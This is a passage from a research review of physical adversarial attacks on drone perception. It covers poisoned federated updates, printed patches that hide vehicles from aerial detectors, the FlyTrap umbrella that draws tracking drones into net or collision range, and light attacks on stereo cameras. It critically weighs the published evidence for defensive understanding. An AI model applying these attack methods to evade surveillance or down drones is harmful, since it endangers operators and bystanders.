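for a well-behaved class of problems. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and the median reaches it when each machine has enough data. Adding more drones shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first, so a fleet with a constant share of hostile members never averages their influence away. Robust averaging limits the damage and cannot remove it. In a small test with wrong labels on 5% of the machines, the median and the trimmed mean recovered most of the accuracy that a plain average lost.

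These guarantees depend on conditions, several of which a drone fleet can violate. The hostile share of accounts must be below one half, but an attacker who can register many false drones may exceed that with a single computer. The trimmed mean must also discard at least as large a share of values at each end as the attacker controls. If two of the twenty drones send −39 and the server drops only one value at each end, the result is $(17-39)/18$, or about −1.2, and the attack succeeds. The median does not require the server to know the hostile share in advance.

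The proofs also assume that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. Suppose twelve honest drones fly over fields and send 0 for some parameter, while eight honest drones fly over snow and send 1. The median is 0, so the server ignores the eight drones over snow and the model never learns about snow.

An attacker can also exploit differences between honest drones' updates. If fifteen honest drones send the whole numbers from −7 to 7, their median is 0. Four hostile drones that all send 7 move it to 2 while staying within the honest range. The wider the honest updates spread, the further a minority can move the median, so Yin and colleagues have to assume limits on how often extreme values occur, with stricter limits for the trimmed mean than for the median.

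Both rules are weaker for large models because they treat each parameter separately and so overlook attacks that shift all of them slightly at once, much like the faint change to 10,000 pixels in the linear detector example. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that if one assumes only that the updates have bounded covariance, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of a thousand for a model with a million parameters. Better estimators avoid that growth but take more computation.

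A backdoor can survive even when every condition of the theory holds, because the theory bounds only the error in the parameters or the average loss. A model may have very nearly the best average loss and still misbehave on a trigger that almost never appears in the data. Robust averaging also doesn't help a company that collects all its images in one place, unless it can divide them by contributor. If poisoned images have reached every part of the collection, taking a median across the parts doesn't help, because there is no clean majority.

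### Where real sensors break the assumptions

Nearly all of this theory describes an attacker who edits the model's input numbers directly, each within its own limit. A physical attacker cannot make some of the changes the theory allows, but can make others that exceed its limits.

An attacker using a printed pattern has fewer possible perturbations because the same pattern has to work in every frame of a flight. A spectrogram also limits the attacker, because each transmitted sample affects every frequency in its window, and every window that contains it, so neighbouring values change together. A model trained against independent changes to each value loses accuracy on clean inputs in order to resist many perturbations that no transmitter could produce.

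It is larger because physical changes need not be faint. A patch can change the pixels it covers by most of the brightness range. Zhang and colleagues note that rotations, shifts and deformations also fall outside the bounded changes they study. A moving drone's camera picks up these changes constantly, with or without an attacker. Mądry and colleagues chose the usual per-pixel limit as a rough stand-in for visual similarity and left better definitions to later research.

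The robust objective also assumes that the correct answer can still be recovered from the perturbed input. This usually holds for a printed pattern, but it can fail under strong jamming or a consistent false satellite signal, and then no choice of parameters helps.

The formulas also treat the distribution $D$ as fixed, although in closed-loop flight it depends on the model's own errors. A drone may see the same patch in hundreds of consecutive frames, and failures in those frames will not be independent. A robust accuracy of 46% on separate photographs therefore cannot be converted into a probability that a flight ends safely.

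Even a proven radius is hard to interpret physically. Exposure control, lens blur and image compression all affect the pixel values that reach the model, so a small change in the scene can cause a large change in those values, and sometimes the reverse. Relating a radius of 0.32 to paint, light or paper would require measuring how much each one changes the pixel values of a particular camera at a particular distance.

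## Camera experiments with digital and printed patterns

In most patch experiments on aerial images, researchers overwrite some pixels in stored photographs with a computed pattern and run a detector on the result. This leaves out the effects of printing, lighting, the camera lens and distance. A few teams have also printed their patterns, placed them in real scenes and filmed them from above, with conflicting results.

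### Patches inserted in software

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to hide parked aircraft from YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector. They had in mind military surveillance in which software sorts drone footage and a human analyst sees only what it flags.

They treated the detector's boxes on the unedited photographs as correct, so average precision started at 100% by definition. Their larger patch lowered it to 5.6%. Covering any part of an aircraft makes it harder to recognise, so they also inserted random noise of the same size, which lowered average precision to 52.3%. About half of the drop therefore did not depend on the computed pattern. With a smaller patch, noise lowered average precision only to 94.0%, while the computed pattern lowered it to 37.8%. The larger patch had more effect overall, but the computed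 pattern made a bigger difference over noise with the smaller one (56 points against 47).

The noise patch is a size-matched control, with the same size and position as the optimised patch but without its pattern. Gazit and colleagues used random noise for the same purpose, transmitting it at the strength of their computed radio signal. Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch, although they expected a printed one to have a similar effect.

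Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested ten detectors on aircraft and again set the clean result to 100%. The table gives average precision for six of them.

| Detector | With random noise | With a patch computed for that detector |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% |
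| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% |

YOLOv2 almost stopped working, but the two newest designs in the table kept nearly three quarters of their average precision even when the attacker had full knowledge of them. Results from older detectors therefore overstate the danger to newer ones.

The patch computed for the smallest YOLOv5 model left that model's average precision at 83.9%, while a patch computed for YOLOv3 lowered it to 75.4%. An attack with full knowledge of the model should be the worst case, so the search for the YOLOv5 patch must have missed a better pattern. A detector can therefore appear robust just because the attack used to test it was weak.

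Lian and colleagues also photographed printed patches, but they pasted the photographs into stored aerial images or placed the prints on scale models of aircraft. They showed examples of failed detections but gave no overall success rate.

### Printed patches on real cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches outdoors. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, at a height of 40 metres, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. For each site, they used photographs of that site to compute patches against a YOLOv3 detector whose parameters they knew. They then placed the printed patches on or around three cars and filmed again.

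Their measures use the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains any object at all. In software, every car has a picture with the patch and an otherwise identical picture without it. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the average relative fall in the score:

$$\text{AORR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{s_i-\tilde{s}_i}{s_i}$$

where $M$ is the number of detections, $s_i$ the score without the patch and $\tilde{s}_i$ the score with it. Outdoors there are no such pairs, because the light and the camera's position change between one film and the next. The objectness score ratio (OSR) therefore compares averages:

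$$\text{OSR}=\frac{\text{mean score with the printed patch}}{\text{mean score without it}}$$

A strong attack gives a high AORR and a low OSR. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.45 and another's from 0.6 to 0.06. The AORR is the average of the two reductions, 50% and 90%, which is 70%. The OSR is the mean score with the patch, 0.255, divided by the mean score without it, 0.75. That gives 0.34, a fall of 66%. The two measures usually give similar results but are not interchangeable.

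The printed patches produced OSRs between 0.197 and 0.748, so the scores fell by 25% to 80%. Whether the detector then misses a car depends on the car's original score and the minimum score for reporting it. For example, if a car originally scores 0.9 and the minimum is 0.5, an OSR of 0.748 lowers the score to 0.67 and the detector still reports the car, but an OSR of 0.197 lowers it to 0.18 and the detector misses the car.

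Du and colleagues tested random patterns only in software, where a random pattern on the car lowered scores by 29% on the side street and 51% in the car park. Printed optimised patterns lowered scores by 66% to 80% on the side street. In the car park, they lowered the three cars' scores by 79%, 49% and 25%, so two of the three falls were no larger than the random pattern's effect in software. The side-street results are good evidence that the optimised patterns have a physical effect, but for those two cars in the car park, the covering alone might explain the result.

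Random strips placed around a car lowered its score by 22% in software, even though they covered no part of it. Lian and colleagues omitted the noise control for patches beside the target, reasoning that such patches don't cover it. The strips' effect suggests that those patches need a control too.

### Why the best digital configuration did worse outdoors

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, returned to the same two sites and the same type of detector. They chose YOLOv3, a 2018 model, because it outputs an explicit objectness score, which makes the effect of a patch easy to follow. They trained it on general photographs and then on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model.

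They compared three configurations in software on the side-street images. Without any patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2%.

| Configuration | Mean average precision, random pattern | Mean average precision, optimised pattern | AORR, random pattern | AORR, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the car | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 72.6% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 85.5% |
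| At the car's sides only | 39.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 67.4% |

The paper's main digital result is the 85.51% reduction for patches around the car. A random pattern in the same position gave a 20.65% reduction, so optimisation accounts for about 65 points. Controls matter even more for mean average precision, because a random pattern on the car lowered it by 36 points and optimisation added only another 14.

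Which configuration was strongest also depends on the measure. Patches around the car reduced the objectness score most, but a patch on the car did slightly more damage to mean average precision. (Simulated weather also did considerable damage by itself, lowering mean average precision from 56.2% to 34.2% with no patch in the picture.)

Outdoors, patches on the car worked better than patches around it. For a grey car parked in the sun, the OSR was 0.251 with a patch on the car and 0.429 with patches around it. For a white car in the same conditions, it was 0.285 and 0.748. Woo and Lee suggest that patches around a car work by changing its context, and so depend on an exact spatial relationship between car, patch and camera. Software reproduces that relationship perfectly, but outdoors it is disturbed by small placement errors, shifts in viewpoint and partial obstruction. A patch on the car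 moves with the car and stays aligned with it.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Car movement cannot be the cause here, because the cars in the direct comparison were parked. That comparison also covers only two cars at one site. Part of the reversal may come from the change of measure, since the patch on the car already lowered mean average precision the most in software.

The physical figures are not new evidence either, because all eleven OSRs and the video frame totals match those of Du and colleagues, whom Woo and Lee cite in the caption of their table of physical results. The two papers therefore describe one outdoor trial with three cars. Woo and Lee add the digital comparison with a third configuration and with mean average precision.

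### A printed test in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that physical patches had no effect. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had a drone follow a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert. They recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on them.

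The patches were designed to attract false detections and so suppress real ones nearby. In software tests on the most accurate of the four detectors, mean average precision fell from 0.71 to 0.14 with a smaller patch and to 0.02 with a larger one, while unoptimised patches of the same sizes had no measurable effect. Mean average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 with the smaller patch and 0.73 with the larger. The detector still found nearly all the vehicles it had found before, but it also produced many false alarms. A large drop in average precision therefore does not prove that an attack has hidden objects from the detector.

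The printed patches did not work as intended in any frame. The researchers checked for simple mistakes. A detector again produced false boxes on close-up phone photos of the prints, so the printing had not destroyed the pattern. When they inserted a patch digitally into the desert footage, it also worked, which ruled out the scenery as the cause.

The researchers suspect that scale explains the printed patches' poor performance. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect entirely. Seven of the eight patches were optimised at a fixed scale, so they were unlikely to work when viewed from a moving drone. For the detector trained on satellite images, the printed patch was also only about one fortieth as wide as the ground area that the digital patch had covered.

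Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current models and methods. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one vehicle and one type of detector and judged the results partly by eye. The detectors were also poorly suited to the site, and in some frames they labelled the Jeep a haul truck or a building. The trial still showed that an attack can be nearly perfect in software and have no visible effect from the air.

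### Matched controls across thirteen test conditions

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested adversarial decals in a simulated city, with a size-matched control for every attack. They restricted the decals to patterns that a printer can reproduce, that fit on a vehicle's flat surfaces and that a camera at altitude can resolve. They optimised the decals on seven vehicles and evaluated them on 2,534 views of three others.

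The study covers eleven models. Four are detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and seven perform semantic segmentation, which assigns a label such as "road" or "vehicle" to every pixel. One segmentation model takes a text description of what to look for. The researchers tried three descriptions with it, so there are thirteen test conditions in total.

They counted an attack as a success only if the model had located the vehicle in the clean view and failed to do so with the decal. The control was an ordinary, unoptimised decal of the same size, and the net effect is the difference:

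$$\text{net effect}=\text{success rate of the optimised decal}-\text{success rate of the control}$$

The optimised decals had little more effect on detectors than the controls did. They succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% to 4.9% for the controls, and the largest net effect was 2.6 percentage points. For the detector FCOS, one decal scored 5.3% and its control 4.9%, so nearly all of the 5.3% reflects the effect of a sticker, not of the optimised pattern.

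Segmentation models varied much more. The largest net effect was 0.596, on DeepLabv3-R101, but that model had located the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 clean views, so the effect comes to about 400 lost vehicles. FCN-R50, which located at least 85% of the vehicles, lost roughly as many with a net effect of 0.181. The effect on the other four models that use fixed classes ranged from 0.013 to 0.127.

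The paper's figure of 0.120 for DeepLabv3-R101 is the difference in average success rate between decals in printable colours and decals in idealised ones. Decals restricted to colours the researchers had measured from their own printer averaged 0.775, against 0.655 for the idealised set, over three runs each. On the text-guided model, the printable decals did worse by about the same amount, and idealised colours also did better on two of the four detectors. A defender therefore cannot rely on a printer's limited colours to weaken a patch. The full set of physical constraints did weaken it in one matched comparison, where success on a segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

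The study also helps explain why published pictures of such attacks look so dramatic. Shrestha and colleagues tested patches on 24 views with one segmentation model. A patch fitted to a single image, without printing constraints, removed 47% of the vehicle's uncovered pixels from the model's output. A patch that had to work on every vehicle and from every height removed only 6.5%. A printed decal seen from a moving drone is much closer to the second case.

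A model based on the Swin Transformer at first seemed practically immune to their attack, which had a success rate of 0.5%, but they then noticed that the optimisation had gone wrong. After they fixed it, the net effect rose to 0.056. As with the small YOLOv5 model, the first score reflected the quality of the attack more than the robustness of the model.

### What 21 pairs of photographs can rule out

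Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without. A model at one fiftieth of full size, photographed from one fiftieth of the distance, fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would. Each photograph therefore corresponds to a full-scale altitude, which for 21 pairs was within the range of altitudes in the simulation. The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

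Zero successes do not mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 21 pairs is $(1-p)^{21}$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133$$

The test detected no transfer in 21 pairs. In the simulation, the success rate for views from almost directly overhead was 0.121, and at that rate 21 pairs would produce no successes about 6.7% of the time. The test was therefore too small to reject the simulated rate at the usual 5% level.

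The bound is probably too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses, and photographs of the same pose tend to succeed or fail together. With effectively seven trials, the same formula would give a bound of about 0.35. The researchers estimate that they would need around 100 pairs to tell a rate of 0.121 from zero.

The three pairs left out of the calculation had effective altitudes below the simulated range. The detector recognised the vehicle in two of their three clean photographs, and the decal hid it in one of those two cases. Two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is consistent with the simulation, where the attack worked best at close range. The researchers reported no success rate for segmentation in the physical test because the segmentation model located the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs.

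Shrestha and colleagues say their result broadly agrees with two independent earlier studies, one by Hartnett and colleagues and one by Woo and Lee. Only the Hartnett study supports it, because Woo and Lee's physical figures come from Du and colleagues and show substantial transfer.

### Newer detectors, thermal cameras and vision-language models

*CDUPatch* (2025) reports far stronger digital effects on more recent detectors. It covers drones with both a visible-light and a thermal camera, and measures success as the share of detections that disappear. On a public set of drone images, the optimised patch removed 70.4% of YOLOv3's detections and 57.5% of YOLOv8's, while random patches removed 11.2% and 2.4%. A patch computed for one detector and tested on another still removed 45% to 57% of detections.

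These figures are hard to reconcile with the net effect of at most 0.026 that Shrestha and colleagues found on a small version of YOLOv8 and three other detectors. The attacker's knowledge of the detector does not explain the gap, because the transferred patches in *CDUPatch* also did well, and RetinaNet barely reacted even to decals computed with full knowledge of it. Their stricter printing constraints and use of unseen vehicles from many angles are more likely reasons, but nobody has run both attacks on the same images. The newest detector in either comparison is YOLOv8, from 2023, so the results may not carry over to the detectors of late 2026.

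*CDUPatch* offers less physical evidence. It shows photographs of undetected cars at distances of 10 to 80 metres and lists ranges within which the patches worked, but it gives no success rate for those flights. It also reports that an optimised patch hid vehicles from the visible-light detector 71.5% of the time, compared with at most 5.5% for plain coloured panels. A caption describes this comparison as real-world, but 71.5% is also the paper's digital result for YOLOv5 on its own drone images, so it may not be a physical measurement.

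Printed patterns are less useful against thermal cameras, which record heat radiation instead of reflected light. The strength of that radiation depends on a surface's temperature and how readily its material emits heat. A pattern made by heating or cooling parts of an object therefore changes with wind and sunshine. *AdvDyn* (2026) identifies drifting temperatures and blurred edges as obstacles for earlier thermal patches outdoors.

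Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, try to avoid this problem by using differences between materials. In their model, a change in air temperature makes the whole pattern brighter or darker but preserves its contrast. They report high success against detectors that combine visible and thermal images, but they tested the idea only in simulated scenes. They also leave out heat reflected from the surroundings, which they justify for typical driving conditions. A drone looks down on surfaces that face the sky, so that assumption would have to be tested from the air.

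*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that cold patches worn by pedestrians defeated YOLOv3 in 92.59% of cases at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The rate was 100% up to 6 metres and fell somewhat by 8.4 metres, as the person became smaller in the image. These tests were done at ground level, whereas Du and colleagues filmed from at least 40 metres.

Researchers have also begun to attack vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. *GeoThreat* (2026) compares general models with models specialised in aerial and satellite images, using attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer. *AirflowAttack* (2026) covers models that interpret infrared images.

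Shrestha and colleagues tested a text-guided segmentation model, which locates objects from a written description. When asked for "a car", the model lost 56% of the vehicles it had located once they carried a decal in idealised colours, and 33% once they carried an ordinary decal. When asked for "a vehicle seen from above", which described the pictures accurately, it located no vehicles even without a decal. For this model, an operator would have more to gain from improving ordinary reliability than from defending against patches.

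### Why the printed trials disagree

Three outdoor or scaled trials report results that one can compare directly. None of them included a printed, unoptimised control.

| Trial | Detector | Height | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 40 m and 60 m | Three cars | Objectness scores fell by 25% to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Mostly about 120 m | One car | No frame showed the intended effect |
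| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet | 21 to 49 m, by scaling | Two die-cast models | No success in 21 pairs |

The type of detector does not fully explain the results. The prints had no effect on Faster R-CNN in the desert, but patches reduced its average precision to 33% in software tests by Lian and colleagues, so it is not generally immune to them. RetinaNet may be harder to fool, since it was barely affected in the simulation either.

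Altitude had a clear effect in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues. For views from nearly overhead, the success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. A distant camera blurs the fine structure of a pattern. Altitude probably also contributed to the failure in the desert, since the patches there worked in close-up photographs. It doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Du and colleagues found an effect at 60 metres and the scaled test found none at less than 50. Height is also only a rough guide to how many pixels a vehicle fills, which depends on the lens and the camera's resolution too.

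The positive result is less certain because controls were missing. A printed random pattern might have reproduced the weaker effects in the car park, though probably not the falls of 66% to 80% on the side street. The missing controls cannot explain why the other two trials found nothing, because those attacks had no successes that a random pattern could account for.

The scaled test used too few photographs to settle whether the rate was 0.121 or zero, but enough to make a large effect unlikely. If the decal had hidden the vehicle half the time, the chance of it failing in all seven independent poses would have been less than 1%. Du and colleagues had thousands of video frames but only three cars. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the large number of frames is little evidence of how the attack would work on a fourth car.

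A better explanation is how closely the preparation of each patch matched the test. Du and colleagues knew the detector, photographed the site in advance and tested there. Hartnett and colleagues optimised their patches on existing image sets that differed noticeably from the test footage, although one set came from an earlier RAND drone shoot of another vehicle in the Californian desert. Shrestha and colleagues used simulated vehicles. Patches fitted to a single image had a much stronger effect, which also supports this explanation. It remains a hypothesis, because no trial has varied the preparation while keeping the detector, height and vehicles the same.

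If it is correct, the danger from a printed pattern depends heavily on whether the attacker can obtain the model and photograph the site. An inspection company that uses a publicly available detector over the same yard every week is more exposed than one that trains its own model and works at changing sites. All of these trials tested only detection, and none included painted military vehicles or drones that steer by a tracker's output.

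## Flight experiments on tracking and distance estimation

Researchers have to let a drone move, or move it themselves, to study how a tracker's errors affect its flight, and few have done so.

### How a tracking box becomes movement

A follow-me drone moves so as to keep the tracking box centred and at its original size. In a simple camera, a person of height $H$ at distance $d$ has an image height of

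$$h=\frac{fH}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The drone can therefore hold its starting distance $d_0$ by keeping $h$ constant, without ever measuring distance.

Suppose a manipulation makes the tracker draw a box that is only a fraction $r$ of the person's true height in the image. The drone flies forward until this smaller box has grown to the original size, which happens when

$$r\,\frac{fH}{d}=\frac{fH}{d_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r\,d_0$$

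If $r$ stays at 0.5 and the drone starts 12 metres from the person, it stops at 6 metres. If the tracker recognises the whole person again at 8 metres, $r$ returns to 1, the box becomes too large, and the drone backs away to 12 metres. If $r$ keeps falling during the approach, the stopping point moves closer too. For the drone to stop half a metre from the person, $r$ would have to fall to about 0.04.

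The position of the tracker's box also matters because the drone turns towards whatever the box contains. A misplaced box can therefore keep the object that caused the error in view, but the control software can break this feedback loop. The research drone that Xie and colleagues built acts on the tracker's output only when its confidence is above a threshold, so an input that merely lowers the tracker's confidence below that threshold would not draw this drone closer.

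### From recorded video to a hand-carried drone

In Xie and colleagues' FlyTrap attack, the person being followed opens an umbrella printed with an optimised pattern. The tracker's box shrinks to part of that pattern, so the drone flies closer. The researchers measured success by three distances: 9 metres, where a net gun can reach the drone; 6 metres, where an attacker could interfere with its sensors; and 0.5 metres, where it can be hit or crash.

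They first tested the patterns in software, on videos of four people in four places, with full knowledge of four trackers. A frame counted as a success if the tracker stayed confident while its box shrank enough and lay within the umbrella. They averaged the results over a range of size and confidence thresholds. The optimised patterns scored 53.6% on average and an unoptimised picture scored 36.0%, so a large part of the effect did not depend on optimisation. The unoptimised picture did slightly better on one tracker. The gap was wider when both the person and the place were new, at 34.0% against 12.6%.

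The paper's 100% success rate comes from the white-box trials that followed. For safety, and to make distances easier to measure, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, until the tracking box had regained its original size. The person and place were the same as in the videos used to optimise the patterns. The team tested six combinations of tracker and pattern from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. They had optimised only some of the patterns with the drone's approach in mind. The table shows the results beside the scores on recorded video.

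| Tracker | Optimised for the approach | Score on video | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | No | 42.0% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| MixFormer | Yes | 78.7% | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| SiamRPN-AlexNet | No | 17.0% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | No | 44.3% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | Yes | 50.8% | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| SiamRPN-MobileNet | No | 32.1% | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

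All 42 trials also ended within 9 metres, but this is weak evidence because some started closer than that. The half-metre results are more informative, as patterns optimised for the approach succeeded in all 14 trials and the ordinary patterns failed in all 28. The formula for the stopping distance explains this difference. In separate recordings, the ordinary patterns shrank the box by a nearly constant factor, while the optimised patterns shrank it more and more at close range.

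Scores on separate video frames would not have predicted these flight results. The two patterns for SiamRPN-ResNet differed by only 6.5 percentage points on video, yet one brought the drone within reach every time and the other never did. The pattern for SiamRPN-AlexNet scored 17.0% on video, but from every starting point it still brought the drone to within 6 metres. A low score on separate frames therefore does not ensure that a tracking drone will keep its distance.

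Carrying the drone by hand tests whether the tracker's error persists as the camera approaches, but it leaves out momentum, wind, vibration and controller delays. A flying drone might overshoot, or lose the target and stop. The number of trials is also small, and seven successes in seven independent trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

### Flights with three commercial drones

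The team flew three commercial drones ten times each: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. They did not know the drones' tracking software. An observer walked alongside and used markers on the ground to estimate the horizontal distance. The researchers combined this estimate with the drone's height.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
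| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

These results come from a single umbrella. The team's other printed umbrellas failed on all three drones, and the one that worked was not optimised for the approach. In software tests, patterns of its type scored 13.1% on trackers they were not made for, while those optimised for the approach scored 4.0%. So the patterns that succeeded every time at half a metre were not the ones that worked on commercial drones. Nobody has shown that a commercial drone can be drawn from 12 metres away into a collision.

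The cause of the effect is clearer than in the printed trials on vehicles. A plain black umbrella produced no reaction in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough to cause the effect. The failed umbrellas also served as a control, since one closely matched the successful umbrella in brightness. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen shows the tracking box shrinking to a small area of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second.

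With ten flights per drone, the rates are imprecise. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and zero in ten with a rate of up to 26%. The drones are also hard to compare. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter ones lack checks on the tracking state that the Mini 4 Pro has. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) points out that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors. Either difference could explain the collisions, as could the starting distance. The two lighter drones had about a metre and a half to travel, while the Mini 4 Pro would have had to cover more than eleven metres.

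The team also flew the drones only within 20 metres, the usual limit for consumer drones following a person. Some patterns still shrank the box at 30 to 40 metres, but only in smartphone recordings. Some police drones have zoom lenses and, according to Xie and colleagues, can track a vehicle from as far as 4.8 kilometres. A zoom lens could make a distant pattern fill as much of the image as a near one does for a consumer drone, though haze, viewing angle and different tracking software might weaken its effect.

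The team surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out whether bystanders would become suspicious, and 158 said that using an umbrella on a dry day was not abnormal. When shown nine umbrellas, ten people picked the FlyTrap one as the most suspicious, and three thought that someone might use it for something illegal. The survey gives little evidence about whether the drone's operator would notice the attack. The controller displays the tracking box, so an operator could see it collapse onto an umbrella. But at the speeds in the Mini 4 Pro recording, the drone covers six metres in just over a second, so the operator would have very little time to take over.

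### Manufacturers' responses and proposed defences

The researchers reported the vulnerability to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method, and How Can It Disable Autonomous AI* (2026), a Military.com article, DJI confirmed that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not intended for military purposes. The article mentions no fix.

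In UC Irvine's announcement (2026), Xie says that the use of autonomous drones in public, or for security and law enforcement, "should be reconsidered". The flights support that caution for drones that follow someone at close range and have no other way to measure distance. They are much weaker evidence about police drones, which the team did not test. Someone followed by a stalker's drone could also use the same method in self-defence.

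Xie and colleagues tested three published defences that check tracking or flight data for consistency, and none reliably stopped the attack. In their conference slides, they call instead for adversarial training and certified robustness methods designed for trackers and fast enough to run in real time. Existing methods mostly protect classifiers, which can only give a wrong label, but a tracker can also follow the right target and misjudge its size. One earlier defence for trackers cleans each image in repeated gradient-based steps. The researchers consider it too slow for a drone, because a tracker that processes fewer frames per second loses its target more easily.

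Adversarial training seems the more practical of the two for a small aircraft, but nobody has yet measured how much it would help here. The training set would also have to cover the whole approach, because a tracker that resists a pattern at 12 metres may still fail at 4 metres. DroneXL suggests that drones check the camera against other sensors before acting on it, which would address the underlying problem of using box size to estimate distance. The site adds that this is not easy on light consumer hardware.

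### An earlier attempt to lead a drone off course

The idea of steering a drone through its own camera is a few years older. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting a printed patch on a second drone to keep it in the victim drone's view. They tested this on a public dataset and expected the attacker to ultimately gain full control of the victim's movements.

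Later that year, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) flew two small multirotors in a laboratory (*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*). One, the victim, ran PULP-Frontnet, a compact network that estimates a person's position and heading from a small image without drawing a box around them. The attackers knew the network's parameters and wanted the victim to fly along a smooth curve one metre wide instead of following a person. They measured the mean distance between the victim and where they intended it to be on the curve.

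| Who was present besides the victim | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| The attacking drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Both | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The first row is the baseline, because no one was trying to lead the victim along the curve. The attacking drone alone reduced the error by only 10 centimetres, less than half of one standard deviation. The third row has the lowest error, partly because the attack stopped working in the second half of that experiment and the victim went back to following the person, whose path happened to bring it closer to the curve.

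The flights show that a patch on another aircraft can distract a tracker from a person in view, but they don't show full control. On stored images, the network's output was very close to the position the attackers had chosen, with a mean loss of about 0.05 for the best method. That loss measures a prediction, not a flight path, so it is not directly comparable with 0.47 metres. It also could not be used to predict how loosely the victim would follow in flight. One physical cause of the loose following was drag on the printed patch, which prevented the attacking drone from flying fast.

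### False distances from stereo cameras

Many drones avoid obstacles with stereo cameras, which measure distance from two images taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance as

$$z=\frac{f\,b}{x_L-x_R}$$

where $b$ is the distance between the two lenses, and $x_L$ and $x_R$ are the point's horizontal positions in the left and right images. The difference between them is the disparity. Suppose $f$ is 700 pixels and $b$ is 0.12 metres. An object with a disparity of 14 pixels is then 6 metres away. If the software wrongly pairs two points that are 84 pixels apart, it reports an obstacle at 1 metre.

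In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) caused such mismatches by shining light into the cameras of a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, without knowledge of its software. They counted a trial as a success if the drone reported an obstacle closer than 6 metres, near enough to trigger avoidance. The attack worked from up to 13 metres away at night and 8 metres during the day. They ran each light pattern three times at each setting.

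Zhou and colleagues also tested the drone in flight. In one mode it stopped and hovered even though the pilot was pushing it forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. While tracking a person, it drifted away from its path. The drone flew 2 to 3 metres high at only 1 metre per second, and they give no success rate for these flights. The attack still worked in rain, snow and wind, but could fail when the drone flew fast or high, or when the surrounding light exceeded 4,000 lux, which is many times dimmer than direct sunlight.

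A drone tracking a target in FlyTrap keeps the misleading pattern in the middle of its own view, but a drone that moves away from a false obstacle may carry its cameras out of the light. The effect then ends unless the attacker keeps aiming at the drone. This attack misled both conventional and learned methods of matching the two images, so robust training of the network alone would not fully solve the problem.

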